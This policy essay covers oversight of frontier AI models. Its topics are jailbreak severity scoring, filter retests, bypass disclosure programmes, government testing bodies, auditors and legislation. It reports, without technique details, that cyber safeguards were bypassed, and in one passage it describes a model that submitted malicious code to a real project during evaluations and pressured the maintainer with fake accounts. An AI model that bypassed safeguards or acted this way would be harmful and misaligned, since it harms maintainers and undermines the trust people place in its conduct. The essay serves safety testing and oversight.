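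An independent panel could check for this bias by scoring old reports without seeing the provider's scores. Suppose the panel scores 30 reports and disagrees with the provider on 15, and the provider's score is lower on 12 of those and higher on three. If the panel and the provider were equally likely to give the lower score, the provider would do so in at least 12 of 15 disagreements only about 2% of the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, whom the company could overrule only with its leaders' approval.

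A government would not necessarily be a neutral scorer either. Chatham House notes that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and that the two were still in court over the label.

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a CVSS severity score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that considers more of this context. The four axes also leave out how a model is deployed, though the same bypass is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

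The same article recommends having an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, maintain the scale, rather than leaving that to the companies whose models it grades. OWASP is already developing a broader AI scoring system, and the article's author is a founding member of that project.

The industry has since moved towards a shared scale, but AI companies still run it. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes. A forum with several competing members is harder for one company to control, but all of them would benefit if a lenient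 baseline made bypasses of their own models look minor.

### The new filter and the retest

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic's account partly contradicts her, but it supports her second prediction, because the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false positives.

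Interpreting the 99% figure also requires knowing the number of attempts. With one miss in 150, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Blocking these requests may also do little good. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that comparison is right, some users might get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. The fix would still be worthwhile if the technique could also have unlocked something only Fable can do, but the comparison didn't settle whether it could.

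According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by misrepresenting an agency whose department had just restricted its products, so CAISI probably did say something close to this. But because the verdict covers both sets of safeguards, it isn't evidence that the new ones are better. It is also somewhat at odds with the government's decision to restrict the model while the old ones were in place.

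CAISI may not be free to explain the verdict. The Center for AI Safety reports that, days after Trump signed the June executive order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Without an account from CAISI, others have supplied their own details. Resilient Cyber, for example, wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claimed only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and thought them strong.

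FAR.AI's July test, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is independent evidence that the new safeguards were strong compared with some rivals'. However, it would not have counted a narrow bypass like Amazon's, so it did not retest the fix.

The main public statements about the case differ greatly in who could check them:

| Statement | Source | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
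| Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and produced one demonstration of an exploit | Amazon's report, as described by Anthropic | Anthropic, the government, and reviewers with the report and the old filter |
| Weaker models could produce the same output | Anthropic | Anyone with the report's test cases and access to the models |
| The new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Amazon, CAISI, or anyone who knew the technique and had access to that version |
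| The new filter flagged more harmless requests | Anthropic | Customers, for their own work; only Anthropic for all users |
| CAISI considered the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | CAISI and officials who saw its results |
| Nobody had discovered a universal bypass by 30 June | Anthropic | Nobody completely, but one earlier working example would disprove it |

Anthropic could make the second statement much easier to check by giving the test cases to several independent teams. The flaws were already known, so this would probably carry less risk than sharing a new attack.

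### Deciding who keeps access

The restrictions of 12 June did not fit the problem in Amazon's report very well. They depended on nationality, but an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one. They also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so they did not need to bypass Fable's filters. Officials may have had a separate concern about foreign access to Mythos, but Amazon's report was not evidence for it.

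The shutdown also harmed defenders. Chatham House notes that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and criticises the government's changes of course as unpredictable and bad for security. Leaving Fable online would have done harm too if the bypass had released more of Mythos's ability than Anthropic believed. A temporary filter blocking a wider range of security work would have been a middle course, but Anthropic would have had to build it quickly and some customers would have lost useful answers.

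The government could make such decisions more predictable by stating in advance how it would respond to each severity level. For example, it might ask a provider to suspend a model only for a CJS-4 bypass and accept a temporary filter for a CJS-3 bypass. Officials and the provider would still argue about the level, but they would have to do so using evidence such as the comparison with weaker models.

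The lifting of the controls does not show why officials changed their minds. They may have been satisfied with the new filter, concluded that the original bypass was minor, or responded to pressure from companies and allies. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. If it does, officials should have test results earlier in the next case.

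### Reporting bypasses like software flaws

Software companies already have a routine for this kind of problem. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact all of them. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988.

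The UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents its work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how far this practice can carry over to AI. The two bodies proposed principles for two kinds of programme, one that pays rewards for bypasses and one that only receives reports. Professional Security reports that the principles build on the cyber centre's guide to vulnerability disclosure and on the institute's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies thought reward programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release.

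Some parts carry over well. A provider can repair a filter on its own servers, so it doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update. Other parts are harder to adapt:

- Software companies can often remove a flaw completely, but a retrained filter usually only lowers the chance that a technique works.
- The parties may disagree about whether there is a flaw at all, as Moussouris and the government did.
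- The same bypass may work on several companies' models, so one company's repair can leave the others exposed.
- Publishing the details can give attackers both a working technique and the harmful answers it produced.

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 follows the software model fairly closely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as unusually open. Anyone can submit a bypass without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so a researcher who wants money for months of work might not take part or might sell the bypass instead.

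Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has much stricter rules. Researchers must be accepted first and may not disclose even fixed bypasses without permission. OpenAI's equivalent is similarly restrictive. Some secrecy makes sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but a permanent ban hides how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the company repairs them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret while letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. They also want researchers to have an explicit right to inform governments and other affected companies.

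Many companies offer less than this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal bypass, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

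Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish how often bypasses occur and how long repairs take. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities made a small start in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

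With such a body, Anthropic and the government could have received Amazon's report at the same time, along with a severity grade from someone other than Anthropic. Amazon could still have called the White House first.

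## Choosing who tests and what they publish

The argument over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because everyone who had examined Amazon's report had a weakness as a source. Anthropic was defending its own product, Anthropic had chosen Katie Moussouris as a reviewer, and CAISI published nothing about its tests. To convince both sides, a tester would need access to the right models and records, the skill to find problems, independence from anyone who gains from the result, clearance to see classified files, and freedom to publish.

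No existing tester has all of these. The table gives a rough judgement of seven kinds of tester.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | US clearance | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Complete | High | None | Probably some staff | High, but it can leave out bad results |
| US government (CAISI, NSA) | Deep, by agreement | High, but CAISI is small | Good towards companies, poor where officials choose the users | Yes | Low since June 2026 |
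| Allied government (UK AISI) | Often deep, but voluntary | High | Good, though it needs the companies' goodwill | Not automatic | Fairly high |
| Federally funded research centre | No role yet under the order | High in cybersecurity | Good towards companies, weaker towards its sponsor | Yes | Probably up to the sponsor |
| Private auditor | Depends on the contract | Varies | Weak if the company pays | Rare | Depends on the contract |
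| Evaluators inside the company | Deepest of any outsider | High, but teams are small | Good at first, may weaken | Rare | High if the contract protects it |
| Open reward programme | Usually a customer's | Very uneven | Good | No | Depends on the rules |

Security clearance matters mainly for verifying claims about access to restricted models. Anyone with the skill and an account can test a public model's filters, but an auditor without clearance could check only the company's side of a government-coordinated access list.

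Reward programmes usually cover filters, but they could also cover unauthorised access to restricted models. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview in April. If Anthropic had paid for reports of such access, one of them might have reported the gap instead of using it for two weeks. A lack of reports would prove little, though, because people who profit from their access have no reason to give it up.

### One government in several roles

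The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Other agencies contribute to the benchmark, but no outside expert could catch a mistake. Suppose the threshold is 70 out of 100 tasks, and errors make five of the tasks impossible. A model that solves 68 would not be designated, even though it solved about 72% of the 95 working tasks.

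Officials also influence who uses the models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, the administration had taken over choosing partners for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House calls participation voluntary.

These roles overlap most in the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that in about April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, to help manage CAISI. Three senior CAISI officials were due to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

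An office that has restricted a model has a reason to prefer test results that justify the restriction, and reassuring results once it has cleared the model. Outsiders would have trouble finding out if someone had altered a result, though these incentives don't show that anyone has.

### What CAISI no longer publishes

In May the administration was expanding CAISI's work, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from its earlier approach. By 10 June the administration had told the agency to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Later events support this account, as Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped,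 and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to an Associated Press article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The agency still publishes some information. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone carrying out a task. Readers can learn how the agency thinks testers should work, but not whether it tested Fable 5.2 or, if it did, how the model performed.

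If CAISI published a result for every model, a missing report would be a warning sign. When it publishes none, readers can't tell from the lack of a report whether a model's filters are weak or strong.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report could show attackers which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system, or reveal a weakness the company has not yet fixed. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts this and agrees that security review before release is reasonable in principle. She argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, but that the public should still learn that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. US export rules offer a precedent. For decades, the government published clear thresholds, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified.

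The administration has resisted even limited disclosure. In September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, it reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project over documents about its testing framework. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

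CAISI also lacks money and stable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for at most ten. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House or the AI industry could soften the agency's findings. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, and more funding would help officials but not the public if CAISI published nothing.

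### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without first giving it to AISI for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had done so. Anthropic said that only US organisations could use the model for now and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week.

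On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

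The security argument is somewhat persuasive. If CAISI found that a new model could break into software used in American hospitals, officials could get the software fixed before more people had access to the model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House was weighing the cyber risks of increasingly capable models at the time.

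Testing can cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, during the institute's own cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI identified the incident in July, found no real-world harm, published a report and tightened its test environment. The US official's reported explanation of the request did not mention the incident, so the incident may have played no part in it. AISI published this report even though the failure was its own and embarrassing, which is fairly good evidence that it is free to report bad news.

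The American reasons explain a short delay better than a long one. US organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published its report, and AISI still did not have it. The policy also seems less uniform than the official suggested, since AISI had tested Astra. However, the US government reviewed Astra before its release, so AISI may have got access only after the US government did.

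The request showed how little Britain's access depended on law. Companies let AISI test their models voluntarily, and the institute could not require it. The export controls in June had already raised fears that access to the most advanced models could disappear without warning. British ministers also had their own systems to protect. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had reportedly warned them that hostile states and terrorists were using AI against sensitive infrastructure. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, while the Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

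On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI models before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters article. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's explanation that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with the report but does not show that the institute received the model before its release.

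Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while the other accounts describe a request. Companies can refuse a request, but Anthropic appears to have complied, so AISI would have lost access either way.

Losing a second tester weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose CAISI has a 60% chance of finding a serious bypass if one exists, and AISI, working separately, has a 50% chance. If CAISI alone tests the filters and finds nothing, the odds that none exists rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. If both test them and find nothing, the factor is 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5), or 5. The second test would add less if the two teams used similar methods. The public probably lost more than this in September, because AISI was more likely than CAISI to publish.

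### Research centres as assessors

One of two proposals the Federation of American Scientists made in October is for the Department of War to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the government's evaluation standards. Universities, other non-profits and companies run these centres for federal agencies, and 12 agencies sponsor a total of 42, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, whose centre, the Software Engineering Institute, is home to CERT/CC.

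The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for authorising cloud services for federal use.

The centres would be less independent of the government. Their working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking help with access and clearance, and the Federation counts them as an advantage. But a centre that relies on the Department of War for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its threshold is wrong. One remedy is to choose a centre that another department sponsors. Another is to require the NSA's director to answer the assessor's objections in writing and send Congress both the objections and the answer.

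The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but it considers the cost manageable because the centres are already equipped and under contract. Time could be the harder problem, since an assessor who needed ten days for each model would use up a third of the government's 30 days. Assessing the benchmark once, before any model arrives, would avoid most of the delay, but it would not catch a mistake in scoring a particular model.

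The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so a company might qualify because it maintains software that many hospitals use. A rejected applicant could then see which condition it had failed, and an auditor could check every partner against the same list.

Published criteria would also help dishonest applicants prepare a convincing application, and officials would have to keep the criteria up to date. These drawbacks seem modest, since reviewers should be checking an applicant's evidence anyway. Publishing the criteria would not show that officials had followed them. As long as the partners' names stay secret, someone with clearance would have to check that.

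### Private auditors and evaluators inside companies

The companies that signed the September commitment have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company, so the terms of the contract matter a great deal. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They recommend several protections:

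- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies.
- Standard contract terms stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between a company and an auditor, in either direction, wait for a cooling-off period.
- Auditors and companies look for ways to pay for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

Companies could pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each of them. A company could then no longer reward an auditor for a favourable report by giving it more work.

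Embedded evaluators would see more than most auditors. Charnock and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators with employee-like access can examine live systems, follow up unexpected findings quickly, and handle sensitive data under the company's physical security. Evaluators who already know the systems and have agreed terms can also start investigating an incident sooner.

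The paper focuses on how companies use AI internally, but its authors want evaluators to cover other areas too. The same access could be used to check both claims about restricted models. An evaluator could check that customers' requests pass through the same filters that outsiders tested, watch what happens after the monitoring system flags an account, and list everyone who can access the restricted model.

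Companies would have to give staff time to the work and accept some risk to their trade secrets, because evaluators may accidentally see sensitive information. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations, and limiting what they can take off site. But too much supervision would defeat the purpose, because the company could steer what evaluators saw.

Evaluators who share an office with the monitoring team for months may also grow close to its members. They might then accept the team's explanations too readily, or soften criticism to keep the relationship pleasant. Some evaluators may hope for a job at the company, which is one reason for cooling-off periods.

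Nuclear power, banking and meat production all have on-site inspection, so embedding evaluators in AI companies is practical. But inspectors in those industries have a legal right to be there, while AI evaluators need the company's permission. A company that dislikes their reports could decline to renew the arrangement.

Rotating staff would help, although each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. A second team could also grade the embedded team's findings without seeing its grades. For example, the second team might rate nine of 20 findings as serious when the embedded team rated only three that way. If that gap grows from one quarter to the next, the embedded team is probably becoming too lenient.

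Charnock and colleagues also propose safeguards against pressure from the company. A company that refuses a request for information would have to give reasons. Serious concerns that remain unresolved would go to its board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, particularly serious ones should go to a government body. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, and the company would then say which recommendations it will adopt.

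### Legal routes to outside testing

Most of this testing depends on a company's consent, and only legislation could create a lasting duty to accept outside testers. Lawmakers and companies have adopted or proposed several approaches.

| Route | What it provides for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations | It binds only the companies that sign it |
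| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers hire a third party each year to audit their compliance | A company could comply and still have weak filters |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Independent audits and security testing of frontier systems | It is a federal bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department tells Congress about reports of serious incidents | It is a federal bill, and incident reports are not tests |
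| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of it |
| Dario Amodei's November plan | Mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside companies | It is an outline for legislation |

The European code comes closest to the testing that the safeguard claim needs, because Appendix 3.5 covers evaluations of the model itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois audit checks compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework that describes how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. A company with a vague framework might find it easy to comply.

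According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is useful for a model sold in two versions, because the number of training operations is the same whether the filters are on or off. The number can also be measured before training ends. But a company could stay just under the threshold, and further training that uses little computing power can make a model considerably more capable. De Mooy would therefore use the threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

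Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would change. If the final version overrode the Illinois law, it would need an audit requirement at least as strong as that law's to avoid reducing outside scrutiny overall.

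The disagreement over licences is about who could stop bad auditing. If auditors didn't need a licence, a firm that approved weak filters could keep selling audits. Licensing also has risks, because few groups have the necessary skill, and officials could use a slow or political process to keep out a critic. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which an accreditation programme is combined with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

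In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for more than his company's draft had reportedly offered. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. That criticism has some basis, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. It applies less to a rule covering only the few developers of the most capable models, and lawmakers could answer part of it by making the evaluators independent of those developers.

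### A minimum public report

Each of these testers could publish a short report without revealing how any bypass works. The table shows an invented example of such a report on a public model's filters.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | The public model through the API, with filter version 14, from 3 to 28 August |
| Claim and scope | Whether security graduates can complete more than two of 100 listed attack tasks; no biology tasks |
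| Access and effort | Six testers, 480 hours and 3,000 attempts; they saw the filters' scores but did not have the unfiltered model |
| Results by severity | No critical bypasses, one high, four medium; the company fixed the high one in six days, and it failed on retest |
| Harmless requests | The filters blocked 31 of 1,000 ordinary security requests |
| Conflicts of interest | The company paid $400,000; one tester worked there until 2024 |
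| Withheld, and why | Prompts, answers and bypass methods, because they could help attackers; nothing else |

An attacker would learn very little from the number and severity of bypasses, but a customer or regulator could see that the filters had failed and that the company had repaired the worst problem. Attackers might search harder if they knew a high-severity bypass was still open, so testers could wait for the repair before publishing, up to a fixed limit such as 90 days.

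A report on restricted access would need different numbers. It might state that the auditor compared 140 approved organisations with 612 active accounts, checked two cloud providers and one contractor, and found three accounts that should not have had access. It should also state whether the auditor saw the government's list. The report could include all of this without identifying a partner.

The tester should write the report, and the company should be able to correct factual errors before publication. Charnock and colleagues would give the company only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The tester would keep control of the text and state whether anything removed was material to the conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous prompt or an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete version to the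 company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

Even accurate reports can mislead if a company chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a model's safeguards have a serious bypass, and the company hires five teams that each have a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team finds nothing is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the company could publish only that team's report. To prevent this, testers could publicly announce each test before it begins, giving the version, the scope and the date by which they will report. Readers could then see when a promised report was missing.

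The government's own reviews need a similar minimum of disclosure. De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. De Mooy also proposes a summary for Congress and prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. After repeated failures, the programme would lapse unless Congress renewed it.
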